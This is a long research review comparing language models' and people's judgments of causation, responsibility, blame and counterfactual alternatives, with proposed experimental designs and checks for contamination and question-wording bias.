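The force rule fits most of these models better than the other six rules do, but the models may not follow it. Its correlation of 0.71 with GPT-4's blame ratings means that it accounts for only about half of the variation in them. The researchers calculated each rating from the probabilities GPT-4 gave to all the possible answers, so the rest isn't random variation between runs. Some of it may arise because the ratings don't rise or fall evenly with force. The ratings may also depend on something that none of the seven rules covers.

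One missing rule would base blame on a player's share of the total force. A force of 3 is most of the total if the partner exerts 1, but less than half if the partner exerts 5. The force rule gives the player the same blame in both cases. Chockler and Halpern's formula, also missing, would make Leo fully responsible for the failed lift because he could have changed the result by himself. Mia's responsibility would be 1/2, because her extra effort would have mattered only if Leo had also tried a little harder.

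The list of rules is also biased towards fitting human judgments. The researchers designed the combined rule because the other six didn't explain those judgments well enough, and nobody has designed a rule in the same way to explain the models' judgments.

All seven rules also ignore why a player held back. People would presumably blame Leo more if he was trying to make Mia lose than if he had a sore back, but each rule would assign him the same blame in both cases. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reports general agreement that a definition of moral responsibility needs intention and knowledge as well as causation. In three experiments about people helping or hindering each other, Sarah Wu and co-authors found that the best account of responsibility judgments combined people's inferences about intentions with their causal judgments.

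Even a rule that fits very well might not describe how a model reaches its answers. The pictures in the human experiment list each player's strength, then effort, then force. If the models' prompts used the same order, a model that relied on the last number about each player would match the force rule without any notion of contribution. Testers could check this by shuffling the order, or by leaving out the force so that the model would have to multiply strength by effort to use it.

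### Newer models and a scarce kidney

No one seems to have published box-lifting results for reasoning models. On a different task, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) found in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* that reasoning models' average responsibility ratings were almost identical to people's. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, seven of them both with and without reasoning.

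In the study's story, two patients need the same kidney. They are alike except that Patient B smokes, drinks heavily, abuses drugs or eats badly, which can contribute to kidney failure. Patient A gets the kidney for that reason. Respondents rated Patient B's responsibility from 1 to 5.

| Patient B's responsibility for | People | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| the behaviour | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
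| the organ failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

The differences between people and the reasoning models were not statistically significant on any question. These averages could hide differences between individual models, but people's and models' ratings also changed in similar ways. When Patient B had given up the behaviour after the diagnosis, people's ratings for the three questions were lower by 0.08, 0.33 and 0.79 points, and those of all the models together were lower by 0.11, 0.46 and 0.89.

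People and the models differed on a second version of the story, which varied whether Patient B had known about the risk, could easily have found out, or had no easy way of knowing. Respondents now rated responsibility for the kidney failure on a scale from 1 to 7. People's average ratings differed by at most 0.41 points between the three cases, while the models' average fell from 5.07 when Patient B knew to 2.08 when Patient B had no easy way of knowing.

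When Patient B knew about the risk, the models were close to people's overall average of 5.17. Testing only that case would have missed the difference, just as testing only successful lifts would have missed GPT-4's reliance on force. The models seem to follow a rule that people are much less responsible for harm they could not have foreseen. Many philosophers would consider this an improvement on the human answers, but it makes the models less like people.

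The models also differed from people about fault, so agreement about responsibility doesn't guarantee agreement about blame. When asked whether it was Patient B's own fault for not getting the kidney, people's ratings averaged 4.84 and the models' averaged 2.90. Patient B didn't know about the risk in some cases, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, because the models' average was still only 3.82 when Patient B had known.

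It also doesn't guarantee the same decision. When asked who should get the kidney, 67.6% of people chose Patient A, while the models chose to decide randomly in 82.6% of trials. They still did so 64% of the time when the researchers put each question in a separate prompt.

Hosseini and colleagues examined written reasoning or explanations from five models to find out why a model would rate Patient B highly responsible but still choose randomly. They found 279 such trials. In 97% of them, the model wrote that Patient B was responsible and then appealed to fairness. They conclude that the models have a stable commitment to fair procedures.

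The texts are weaker evidence for this than the percentage suggests. A program sorted them by keywords, and almost any defence of a random choice will mention fairness. A model's stated reasons also may not have produced its choice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models' moral explanations, found that some models gave sophisticated justifications for choices that reflected much simpler moral reasoning.

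### Looking for the steps inside the model

Yu and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by examining models' internal activity. They based their work on five features that attribution theory treats as steps towards a judgment of responsibility or blame:

- **intention:** whether the person acted deliberately
- **voluntariness:** whether the person acted freely, without orders or pressure
- **foreknowledge:** whether the person knew or should have foreseen what would happen
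- **controllability:** whether the person was able to prevent it
- **obligation:** whether the person had a duty to prevent it.

The researchers first tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about whether a person's responsibility or blame was high, medium, low or none. Grok-4.3 did best, with an average accuracy of 58%. Always answering "high" would score 43% on the responsibility questions and 32% on the blame questions. The correct answers came from two psychology experts, and the researchers kept only the questions on which both agreed. The scores therefore measure agreement with the two experts on clear cases, not with people in general.

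The researchers also wrote a fixed rule based on the theory and gave it the correct values of all five features. It matched the experts on 46.9% of the blame questions but only 33.5% of the responsibility questions, which is worse than always answering "high". As in Zhang and colleagues' tests, identifying the relevant features is not enough without combining them correctly.

Yu and colleagues studied the internal activity of five small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict each feature from a model's internal activity just before it answered. Intention and obligation were the easiest to predict, with accuracies approaching 90% in three of the models, compared with 50% for guessing.

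A model could contain this information without using it, so the researchers also altered the model's activity. They pushed it in the direction the probe associated with a feature to see whether the judgment became harsher, and in the opposite direction to see whether it became milder. For intention and obligation, the judgments changed as predicted in all five models when the push was made 60% or 80% of the way through the network. A change counted only if it exceeded the effects of equally large pushes in random directions.

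Controllability had the fewest significant effects. It is the feature closest to the counterfactual rules in the box-lifting game, because it concerns whether the person could have prevented the outcome. The parallel is suggestive, but the two studies used mostly different models, and a nonsignificant result doesn't prove that a model ignores a feature.

The successful tests don't show that the models judge as people do, either. Llama-3.2-1B passed the tests for intention and obligation, yet it agreed with the experts on only about 15% of the questions, which is worse than random guessing. Its rankings of who was more responsible or blameworthy within a story were almost unrelated to the experts' rankings.

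The pushes might also have worked by acting directly on the answer, without changing anything the model represented about intention or obligation. People in the stories who act deliberately or have a duty tend to get harsher judgments, so a probe trained just before the answer could partly detect that the model is about to output "high". Pushing in that direction would then make "high" more likely. When the researchers made the changes earlier, at the end of the prompt, the effects were less consistent across models and features. A useful control would train a probe on the model's answer and remove that direction before testing the features.

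Applying the same technique to the box-lifting game would give a more precise test, because strength, effort and force have exact values. Llama-3.1-70B would be a suitable model because its weights are public, so researchers can alter its internal activity, and its blame ratings correlated at 0.73 with the force rule. If these ratings depend on force, changing the model's internal representation of a player's force should change the blame it assigns. Changing its representation of strength or effort without changing that of force should have little effect.

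## Testing which alternatives a model treats as close to what happened

In the box-lifting game, the rules determined which alternatives mattered, because each player could only have tried harder or less hard. Everyday stories don't limit the alternatives this way. When someone misses a ferry, dozens of things could have gone differently, and people usually think of one or two. A language model could work out the consequences of any alternative correctly and still bring up different alternatives than people do.

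### The argument from a shared world

There is a natural argument that a good enough model will share people's counterfactuals:

1. A model with an accurate picture of the world has the right causal model of it, and so, roughly, do people.
2. A causal model fixes what would have happened if something had been different.
3. So the model and people will agree about what would have happened.

The argument fails at its second step, though the first is also debatable. A causal model gives an answer only after someone specifies what changes and what stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, list choosing the fixed facts as the first stage of evaluating any counterfactual, whether with possible worlds or with causal models. They add that people can rank worlds by similarity in many ways, and that different rankings can give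 contradictory verdicts.

Take the question "What if Smith had won the election?" Suppose everyone agrees on these rules:

- Smith wins the presidency if the economy is bad or the rival is caught in a scandal.
- Smith's party wins the legislature if the economy is bad.
- Smith's tax cut becomes law if Smith wins and the party controls the legislature.

In fact the economy was good, there was no scandal, and Smith and the party both lost. Would the tax cut have become law if Smith had won?

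| What changes | Party wins the legislature? | Tax cut becomes law? |
|---|---|---|
| only the presidential result | no | no |
| the rival is caught in a scandal | no | no |
| the economy is bad | yes | yes |

Two people could accept all the rules and facts and still disagree about the tax cut. The first row is an intervention and the other two are backtracking, which *Transporting the Past* (2026) describes as complementary ways to read a counterfactual. Even the first row is vague about whether the votes changed or only the count. There might have been a recount if only the count changed, and if some voters changed their minds, something must have caused them to.

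In *The Simulation Heuristic* (1981), Kahneman and Tversky noticed the same ambiguity in predictions. Someone who imagines a civil war in Saudi Arabia could change as little about the world as possible to allow for it, or could first adjust everything else to make the war unsurprising.

Other questions, such as "How could the accident have been avoided?", specify the outcome but not the change that would have produced it. A causal model can list every change that would have worked, but it doesn't rank them.

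As the next part shows, people don't judge closeness by probability alone, so a model with accurate probabilities wouldn't necessarily agree with them. A defender of the argument could reply that an accurate picture of the world also includes people, so a model could learn which alternatives they find close. But the agreement would then come from knowledge about people, and the causal model wouldn't guarantee it. A model could also have this knowledge without using it in its own answers. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether models and people treat the same alternatives as close.

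### What people undo

Psychologists study which alternatives people treat as close to what happened by using undoing tasks, in which participants read about an outcome and say how it might have been different. In Kahneman and Tversky's best-known story, Mr Jones, a bank executive, is driving home. He brakes at an amber light, although he could easily have driven through. When the light changes he starts to cross, and a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car and kills him.

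Some students read that Jones had left work at his regular time but driven home along the shore to enjoy the view. Others read that he had taken his regular route but left early to do some chores. All of them then completed the thought "If only..." as his family and friends might have. The table shows what the students changed in their first completions.

| Change | Route was unusual | Time was unusual |
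|---|---|---|
| his route | 51% | 13% |
| when he left work | 3% | 26% |
| stopping at the amber light | 22% | 31% |
| the teenager being there | 20% | 29% |
| something else | 5% | 2% |

(The percentages come from the published counts, which add up to 65 and 62 answers, although the text gives group sizes of 62 and 61.)

A different route or a different departure time would presumably have saved Jones in either version, but the students were much more likely to change whichever of the two was unusual. Kahneman and Tversky compare changing an exception back to the norm to going downhill in cross-country skiing, which is easier than climbing back up. The distance between two situations therefore depends on which one you start from, so a measure that gives the same distance both ways, such as the similarity between two sentences, can't capture it.

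However, the unusual event wasn't always the most popular choice. When Jones left early, more students changed the amber light or the teenager than the time he left. A model that always changed the unusual event would be more predictable than people.

None of the students wrote that Jones would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier, though this would have been a tiny change and about as probable as what happened. People's sense of which alternatives are close therefore follows neither probability nor the physical size of the change.

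The alternatives people imagine also depend on whose point of view they take. In another version of the story, the teenager, Tom, had grabbed the car keys from a table during a quarrel with his father. Of the students who completed "If only..." as Tom's relatives might, 68% removed him from the scene, most often by keeping the keys off the table. Only 28% of those who answered as Jones's relatives might mentioned Tom.

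Byrne, Culhane and Tasso (1995), in *The Temporality Effect in Thinking about What Might Have Been*, summarise three more tendencies from earlier experiments:

- People undo events that someone controlled, such as stopping at a pub, more than events that nobody controlled, such as a tree falling across the road.
- They undo actions more than omissions. Moving money into shares that then fall is easier to undo than leaving it there.
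- They undo the latest of several independent events.

Frosch, Hancock and Egan (2015) tested the effect of controllability using stories in which one factor caused a bad outcome and another enabled it. When only one factor was controllable, participants more often imagined undoing that one.

The order effect is strongest in simple games. In one, two players each toss a coin, and both win £1,000 if the coins match. The first gets heads and the second gets tails. Byrne and colleagues report that more than 80% of participants in the original study found it easier to imagine the second toss coming out differently. In a bachelor's thesis, Killingberg (2023) found the effect again in preregistered replications of this study and a related one, with 211 and 664 participants.

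The tendency to undo the last event is weaker in everyday stories. Segura and McCloy (2003), in *Counterfactual thinking in everyday life situations*, told students about Maria, who does some household tasks, leaves the house and has a car accident. When the story had nine tasks, 26% of the students mentally undid the last one, and no more than 10% undid any other. When it had three, 29% undid the last one, compared with 19% and 17% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

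Their second experiment combined order with a social norm. One of Maria's nine tasks was now reading a magazine, which she did only for herself. 31% of students undid this task when it came first, 40% when it came last, and 19% when it came in the middle. Even in the middle, more students undid it than any other task.

These tendencies can also reverse. In a card game from Dixon and Byrne's (2011) *"If only" counterfactual thoughts about exceptional actions*, Peter usually bets €10, but this time bets €20 and loses. Each version of the game had two groups of 30 students, one of which first explained which bet was best. The table shows which bet the students imagined instead.

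| Version | Usual €10 bet | Unusual €30 bet |
|---|---|---|
| Peter would have lost with either bet | 43% and 67% | 10% and 10% |
| Peter would have won with the €30 bet | 10% and 17% | 67% and 57% |

In the second version, the player with the best cards would have dropped out if Peter had bet €30. Students had to work this out from the rules of the game, so a causal model helps determine which alternative people choose by ruling out changes that wouldn't have helped. When several changes would have helped, as in the story about Jones, something else must determine which one people choose.

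### The nearest evidence on models

Tests of counterfactual reasoning usually give a language model the change and require it to infer the result. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) defines the task this way. Searches of arXiv and the web found no study in which models had to undo an event or rank alternatives by closeness to what happened, though several studies cover part of the question.

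One test asks models for the smallest change that would have altered a result. Kasirzadeh and Smart give the example of a loan applicant who was refused with an income of $40,000 but would have got the loan with $60,000. If the real threshold is $50,000, then $60,000 is a valid answer but a larger change than necessary, and an applicant with $45,000 would still be refused. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found both faults when models explained their own predictions about tables of data. The changes the models suggested usually reversed the prediction but were much larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most of the answers failed to reverse the prediction.

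This tests whether models can predict their own behaviour. The researchers chose how to measure the size of a change, so the results don't show which changes people or models would consider close.

Other studies test whether models distinguish unlikely events from ones that can't happen. *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that people reliably distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones, and that the two can also be told apart by the probabilities language models assign to sentences. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found that the direction in models' internal activity that separates probable from improbable events correlated with people's ratings of how likely the events were, and that the direction that separates impossible from inconceivable events correlated with how easy they were to imagine. But according to *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), models' predictions do not reliably separate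 impossible events from improbable ones.

Even a model that got all of these distinctions right could differ from people in which alternatives it treats as close to what happened. Kahneman and Tversky describe two travellers who reach the airport 30 minutes late. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Of the students they asked, 96% said that the second man would be more upset. Arriving half an hour earlier is plausible, but it seems further from what happened than arriving five minutes earlier.

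*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) reviews evidence that the options that come to people's minds tend to be both common and good, and proposes that models' answers likewise mix what is usual with what is desirable. If models' answers about past events also follow this pattern, models might share people's preference for alternatives that are normal and lead to better outcomes. Nobody seems to have tested this with undoing tasks.

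### When "if" sentences sound acceptable

In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025) compared models' and people's judgments of sentences of the form "If A, then B", such as "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working". The TV probably will be working, but the sentence sounds odd because the socks have nothing to do with it. They tested whether models' judgments depend only on how probable B is given A, or also on whether A is a reason to expect B.

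The researchers used 144 sentences of the form "if A, then B" from an earlier experiment with people, each belonging to one of 12 short scenarios. In one scenario, Nicole has sensitive skin and wants a light tan. Its sentences included the claims that if she sunbathes she will get sunburned (A supports B), that if she sunbathes she will stay pale (A counts against B), and that if she knows what a computer is she will get sunburned (A is irrelevant to B). The initial likelihoods of A and B also varied.

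Two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Qwen 2.5 each rated every sentence five times on a scale from 0 to 100. In separate prompts, they rated how probable B was, supposing A.

On that scale, people's ratings averaged about 69 when A supported B and about 25 otherwise. When the models rated the sentences without seeing any examples, the larger Qwen model came close, averaging 66 for the supporting sentences, while the other three averaged between 51 and 56. All four models averaged between 13 and 31 for the remaining sentences, so the overall pattern was similar to people's.

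The models differed more in how they combined the two factors. After adjustment for probability, the larger Qwen model rated supporting sentences 30 points higher than irrelevant ones. The difference was only 1 point for the larger Llama model, so it judged the sentences almost entirely by probability. With three worked examples in the prompt, the difference for Llama rose to 19 points.

A higher probability raised people's ratings most when A supported B. Most models that were given examples or asked to reason step by step either showed no clear difference between supporting and opposing sentences or reversed the human pattern. Larger models were not consistently closer to people.

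As few as three people rated some of the sentences, so the human averages for single sentences are rough. The models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with newer ones. The sentences are also about what will happen rather than what would have happened, and they supply A. They therefore test whether a model connects a change with its consequences as people do, which is only part of judging closeness. Someone who sees that the TV doesn't depend on the socks should keep the TV the same when imagining Mark barefoot, but that doesn't show whether they would have chosen to change the socks.

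### Why the choice of alternatives matters

The responsibility experiments suggested that people assign blame partly by considering what someone could have done instead, so the alternatives they consider can change how much they blame that person. Heintz, Kovacevic and colleagues (2025), in *The causal role of counterfactuals in responsibility ascriptions to ignorant agents*, studied judgments of people who cause harm without knowing it. Participants held such a person more responsible after imagining that person acting differently than after imagining the victim acting differently.

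Alternatives from a language model can have a similar effect. Kirfel, Engelmann and Nussberger report in a 2025 conference abstract, *Human vs. LLM-Generated Possibilities Shape Moral Judgments*, that people blamed someone more after considering options generated by a model than after generating options themselves. The researchers attribute this to people relying on a limited default set of options, while models produce a broader set.

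This is the most direct evidence so far that models and people come up with different alternatives. However, the abstract gives no model name, sample size or effect size. Reading a list also differs from writing one, and a list of six things someone could have done may make that person look worse, whoever wrote it. A useful control group would read an equally long list written by other people.

If the result holds, someone who asks a chatbot what a colleague could have done differently may blame the colleague more, even if everything the chatbot lists was possible.

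### How to test undoing

The missing experiment would give people and models the same stories. The stories should be new, because a model may have read about the results for the well-known story about Jones.

1. Write stories in which two events each made the difference to a bad outcome. For example, Ana drives to a ferry and misses it by five minutes. On the way, she stopped in one village, which cost her ten minutes. In another, she didn't take the bypass, which also cost her ten minutes. Without either delay, she would have caught the ferry.
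2. Vary whether she controlled each event, as in the table below.
3. Vary which event happened first. Together with step 2, this gives eight versions of the story.
4. Ask for a free completion of "Ana thought, 'If only...'" and record what the first answer changes.
5. Ask which is easier to imagine, that she hadn't stopped or that she had taken the bypass. Half of the respondents should see these options in the opposite order.
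6. Ask whether she would have caught the ferry if she hadn't stopped, and whether she would have caught it if she had taken the bypass.

| | Under her control | Outside her control |
|---|---|---|
| Action: she stops | she wants a coffee | the police wave her down |
| Omission: she doesn't take the bypass | she prefers the view in the village | a fallen tree blocks it |

The free completion has to come first, because the later questions name the alternatives. Each person should see only one version of a story, and each model should get each version many times in separate conversations. The person who sorts the completions shouldn't know which came from models. A second person should sort some of them, as in Dixon and Byrne's first experiment, where the two scorers agreed on 88% of the answers they both scored. Testers should expect many completions to change something else, as between 24%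 and 35% did in Segura and McCloy's first experiment.

Step 6 tests the argument from a shared world. If people and a model answer "yes" to both questions, they agree on the parts of the causal model that matter here. If they still undo different events, sharing a causal model was not enough to make them choose the same events to undo.

A model might undo the later event only because it comes last in the text, so some versions of Ana's story should tell the later event first. Segura and McCloy describe experiments in which the story mentioned the second player's move first, and people still undid the move that happened second.

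The figures below are invented. They show how often people and two models choose to undo the stop in step 5, in the four versions where Ana controls only one event.

| Ana controls | Later event | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the stop | the stop | 84% | 98% | 85% |
| the stop | the bypass | 72% | 90% | 35% |
| the bypass | the stop | 44% | 20% | 75% |
| the bypass | the bypass | 32% | 8% | 25% |

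The effect of control is the average of the first two rows minus the average of the last two. For people, this is 78 − 38 = 40 points. The effect of order is the average of the rows in which the stop came later minus the average of the other two, or 64 − 52 = 12 points. The preference for undoing the action is the overall average minus 50, or 58 − 50 = 8 points.

| Effect | People | Model A | Model B |
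|---|---|---|---|
| control | 40 | 80 | 10 |
| order | 12 | 10 | 50 |
| action | 8 | 4 | 5 |

We can compare rankings by checking, for each pair of versions, whether the model and people agree about which one makes the stop easier to undo. Model A agrees with people on all six pairs and Model B on five, even though Model B mostly undoes whatever happened last. Model B disagrees with people only on the pair formed by the second and third rows, where control and order favour different events. A test should include many such conflicts, because the other pairs can't show which factor matters more to a respondent.

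The average gap between the percentages wouldn't distinguish the models either, since it is 20 points for Model A and 19 for Model B. When the effects are measured separately, control has twice as much influence on Model A's answers as on people's, and almost none on Model B's.

With 100 answers to each version, the standard error of the order effect would be up to 5 points, so an effect of 12 points would only just stand out from chance. Combining results from many stories would reduce the standard error.

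### How to test what stays fixed

Undoing tasks show only what people change. To test what they leave alone, researchers can supply the change and ask about other facts one at a time. After "Suppose Smith had won the election", they could ask whether the economy would have been worse, whether Smith's party would have won the legislature, and whether the tax cut would have become law. Someone who says the economy would have been worse is probably backtracking.

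The percentage of people who say a fact would have stayed the same measures how firmly they hold it fixed. Testers can rank the facts by this percentage and compare the ranking with a model's, as in the undoing test.

The same method would supply the human answers missing from the false-premise tests, such as the question of what language people would speak if Paris were in Spain. If 60% of people said "Spanish" and the rest said "French", a model's answer of "French" would match the answer of 40% of people.

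## Checking that agreement is not an artefact of the test

Suppose a model answers "French" to a question about a Spanish Paris exactly as often as people do. The match may reflect a shared judgment, or the test may have produced it. The survey may have been in the model's training data, or the wording of the question may have pushed the model towards the popular answer. The people surveyed may also differ from most other people.

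### Stories the model may have read

The story about the receptionist's pens has been in print since 2008, along with people's answers to it, so a model might name Professor Smith from memory. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four popular psychological questionnaires and found that they could recall the items and how they are scored, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score.

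The most direct check is to ask the model to reproduce the test items. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version where the tester deletes part of an item, such as a keyword or an answer option. If the model can fill the gap, it has probably seen the item before.

Testers can also ask a model which study a story comes from. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 175 psychology experiments as part of a much larger comparison of people and models. Without web access, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the paper's exact title for 29 experiments (16.6%), Gemini 3 Flash for 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. Models did not match people significantly better on the experiments whose titles they recalled more accurately (correlations were between 0.10 and 0.12).

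This is only partly reassuring. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation of 0.108 is compatible with a true value of about 0.25, and a model can remember a story or a finding without remembering the paper's title. Searching the web for the test items isn't a good substitute. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), such searches missed about 38 percentage points of the memorisation that models' behaviour revealed on science and maths questions.

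*Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) cites a finding that models do surprisingly well on tasks released before their training data was collected. A tester could therefore also compare how well a model matches people on experiments published before and after its training data was collected, as long as the two sets are otherwise similar.

Rewriting the stories tests whether the model's answers depend on the original wording. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) did this with the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley to save several people at the cost of one. The model Aya-23 35B favoured diverting it in 2.8% of its answers to the classic wording and 100% of its answers to an equivalent version. GPT-4o mini's figures were 98.8% and 100%. Memory of the classic debate could explain the change in Aya's answers, but so could ordinary sensitivity to wording. Memory could also explain GPT-4o mini's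 consistency, if it recognised the trolley problem in the new version.

A stronger check reverses the feature that matters, so that the remembered answer no longer fits.

| Version | Model that remembers the published answer | Model that follows the rule in the story |
|---|---|---|
| original: professors may not take pens | the professor | the professor |
| reversed: assistants may not take pens | the professor | the assistant |
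| new setting: staff may not borrow the visitors' umbrellas | no remembered answer | the member of staff |

However, a model that has read that people tend to name rule-breakers could pass all three versions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* similarly distinguishes word-for-word memory, which paraphrasing deals with, from memory drawn from many texts, which only new material can expose. For causal judgment, the test would have to use a pattern that nobody had published when the model was trained.

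### How the question is asked

A new story can still give a misleading result if the question favours one answer. A model's answer that Billy caused the motion detector to go off may only reflect a bias towards the word "yes", or towards whichever option comes first. Reversing the question helps to separate these biases from the model's causal judgment.

Suppose a model answers "yes" 50% of the time when asked whether it is right to say that Billy caused it, and 10% of the time when asked whether it is wrong to say so. Its answers then count Billy as a cause 50% of the time on the first question and 90% on the second. The average, 70%, is a better estimate of the model's judgment than either figure, and the 40-point gap measures its bias towards answering "no".

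*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measured such gaps in ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million answers. The study also swapped the order of "yes" and "no". If the pull towards "no" is 40 points when "yes" comes first and 20 points when "no" comes first, the word itself accounts for 30 points, the average of the two. Position accounts for 10 points, half the difference, in favour of the option that comes last.

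Some of the gaps were very large. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 points less likely to endorse a course of action when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". The word accounted for 70 of those points and the position for 21, although this estimate rests on fewer usable answers than Huang had planned.

GPT-5.6-Luna had a gap of only 8 points, so it would have passed a check that only reversed the question. But when Huang labelled the answers A and B, the model showed a 42-point preference for whichever label affirmed the statement in the question. In the yes/no version, an opposite bias towards the word "no" may have hidden this preference. With more reasoning, Sonnet 4.5's gap shrank by 70 points. Luna's gap stayed about the same, but its preference for the affirming label fell from 42 points to 22.

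The effects were largest on dilemmas where the model didn't clearly favour one answer, so they may also be especially large for causal stories that people disagree about. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with causal stories, and the effect sizes could differ there.

Rating scales did better in Huang's test. Ratings typically differed by only 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent versions of a question, on a scale from −1 to 1. Free text also worked well. Models stated their decisions in their own words, and two other models classified the decisions, agreeing on 99.3% of them. The classified decisions typically correlated at 0.87 with the ratings. But *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that wording can still affect ratings, and recommends also presenting the scale in reverse and averaging the answers.

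People's moral judgments also shift with order and wording, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes it as unsettled whether models' judgments shift more. Testers should therefore vary the questions in the same way for people and models. They also shouldn't treat every shift as a fault, because, as *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out, different answers to two paraphrases are not evidence of failure if the paraphrases can reasonably be read as having different meanings. "Did Billy cause it?" and "Did it happen because of Billy?" may be such a pair, and people's answers to both would help to show whether they are.

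### A verdict or a prediction

When a model's answer probabilities aren't available, testers have to estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly, and the answers often vary less than people's do. In Wu, Wang and colleagues' experiments, the variability of repeated answers was 72% of the human level for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus.

The researchers asked models to answer the questions repeatedly and also to estimate how a group of people would answer. They scored the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the human one from 0 (identical) to 1. In the text experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro's median distance was 0.29 for its repeated answers and 0.11 for its estimates. For comparison, two halves of the human participants differed by 0.05 on average, and a program that spread its answers evenly over the options scored 0.28. Gemini's own answers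 were about as far from people's as that program's were, but it could predict people's answers fairly well.

Even asking for the model's own answer may encourage it to imitate people. The standard prompt in CogGym begins "You are a participant in a cognitive science experiment", which a model could take as an instruction to act like a typical person. To avoid this, a tester can ask for a verdict without mentioning an experiment, and use a separate conversation to ask what most people would say.

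### Which people, and under what conditions

Many of the human answers used to test models come from American students or from people recruited online in the US and UK. Results are fairly stable within such groups. Wu, Wang and colleagues repeated 15 experiments with new online participants, whose average answers explained 84% of the variation in the original ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers explained 62%. In three experiments, Gemini's answers were closer to the original participants' answers than the new participants' were.

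There is much less evidence about other cultures. Bender and Beller argue in *The Cultural Fabric of Human Causal Cognition* that all humans share basic abilities, such as recognising causal events in infancy, but note that researchers have rarely studied the role of culture.

*Making sense of (exceptional) causal relations* (Le Guen, Samland and colleagues, 2015) compared German students, Mexican students and speakers of two Mayan languages, Tseltal and Yucatec. For each of eight everyday events, the study varied what the actor intended and whether the action produced the outcome. In one version, a hunter accidentally pulls the trigger of an unloaded gun, and a deer nearby drops dead at that moment. Participants said whether the actor caused the outcome and whether it would have happened if the actor had not been there.

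| Group | "The actor caused it": action produced outcome | "The actor caused it": it didn't | "Not without the actor": action produced outcome | "Not without the actor": it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German students (64) | 80% | 22% | 75% | 25% |
| Tseltal speakers (16) | 58% | 30% | 100% | 78% |
| Yucatec speakers (16) | 89% | 42% | 84% | 39% |
| Mexican students (8) | 59% | 25% | 69% | 41% |

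In every group, people were more likely to call the actor a cause when the action had produced the outcome. But the Tseltal speakers were less likely than the German students to do so, and more likely to say that the outcome depended on the actor's presence. A model that matched the German students would therefore differ from the Tseltal speakers in opposite directions on the two questions. Le Guen and colleagues suggest that the Tseltal speakers may have thought of the actor as a witness, without whom there would be no story to tell.

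These differences are uncertain. The groups were small and differed in education. The German students wrote their answers on a form that offered "maybe", while the others answered aloud. The statistical tests also counted every answer separately, although each Mayan participant gave eight answers to each question.

Other studies suggest that the direction of an effect may be more widely shared than its size. Willemsen, Newen and co-authors report that people in China, Germany, Poland, the United Arab Emirates and the US all gave more blame and causal responsibility to the higher-ranking of two people who made a decision together, though the size of the effect depended on how each culture views hierarchy. Knobe argues that philosophical intuitions in general are surprisingly similar across demographic groups, even in studies that find significant differences. But *Agents and Patients in Physical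 Settings* reports that the difference between German and Tongan speakers in how they assigned causes in physical events was larger than the effect of changing the wording within either group. A claim that a model judges "as people do" should therefore specify which group of people it refers to.

People and models also need the same instructions. If a tester excludes people who fail a comprehension check but keeps every answer from the model, the comparison favours the people. CogGym avoids some accidental differences by generating the web page for people and the prompt for models from the same file.

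### When people and models make the same mistakes

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on 433 short problems about everyday events. In one problem, a painting is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. The painting is still north of Ali, but people answered only 58% of problems of this type correctly. They did slightly better, at 64%, when the problems mentioned something distant, such as a city.

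The model gemma-4-12b also did better with distant places. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, its preference for the right answer correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy, the closest match of any model, although it answered only 61% of the problems correctly, compared with 71% for people. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, but they matched people less closely because they avoided many of the mistakes people made.

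Wu, Wang and colleagues found no such conflict between accuracy and human-likeness. In the 11 of their experiments that reported accuracy, Gemini matched people better where it was more accurate relative to them. But the researchers had chosen experiments in which people do nearly as well as possible, so people made few mistakes that a better model would avoid.

Shared mistakes can be more informative than shared successes. Suppose two solvers each get 80 of 100 questions right. If their results are unrelated, they should both be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on about four. If they are instead both wrong on 15, they will both be right on 75. Seventy-five is only slightly higher than expected, since any two good solvers agree on most questions, but 15 is almost four times the expected number, so something must be making them fail on the same questions.

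Agreement between models and people need not come from a shared way of thinking. Some questions may be harder for everyone. DeepSeek-R1 made few mistakes, yet it wrote longer reasoning for the problems that people more often got wrong. Models also learn from human-written text, so they could pick up human mistakes without going through the steps that led people to make them.

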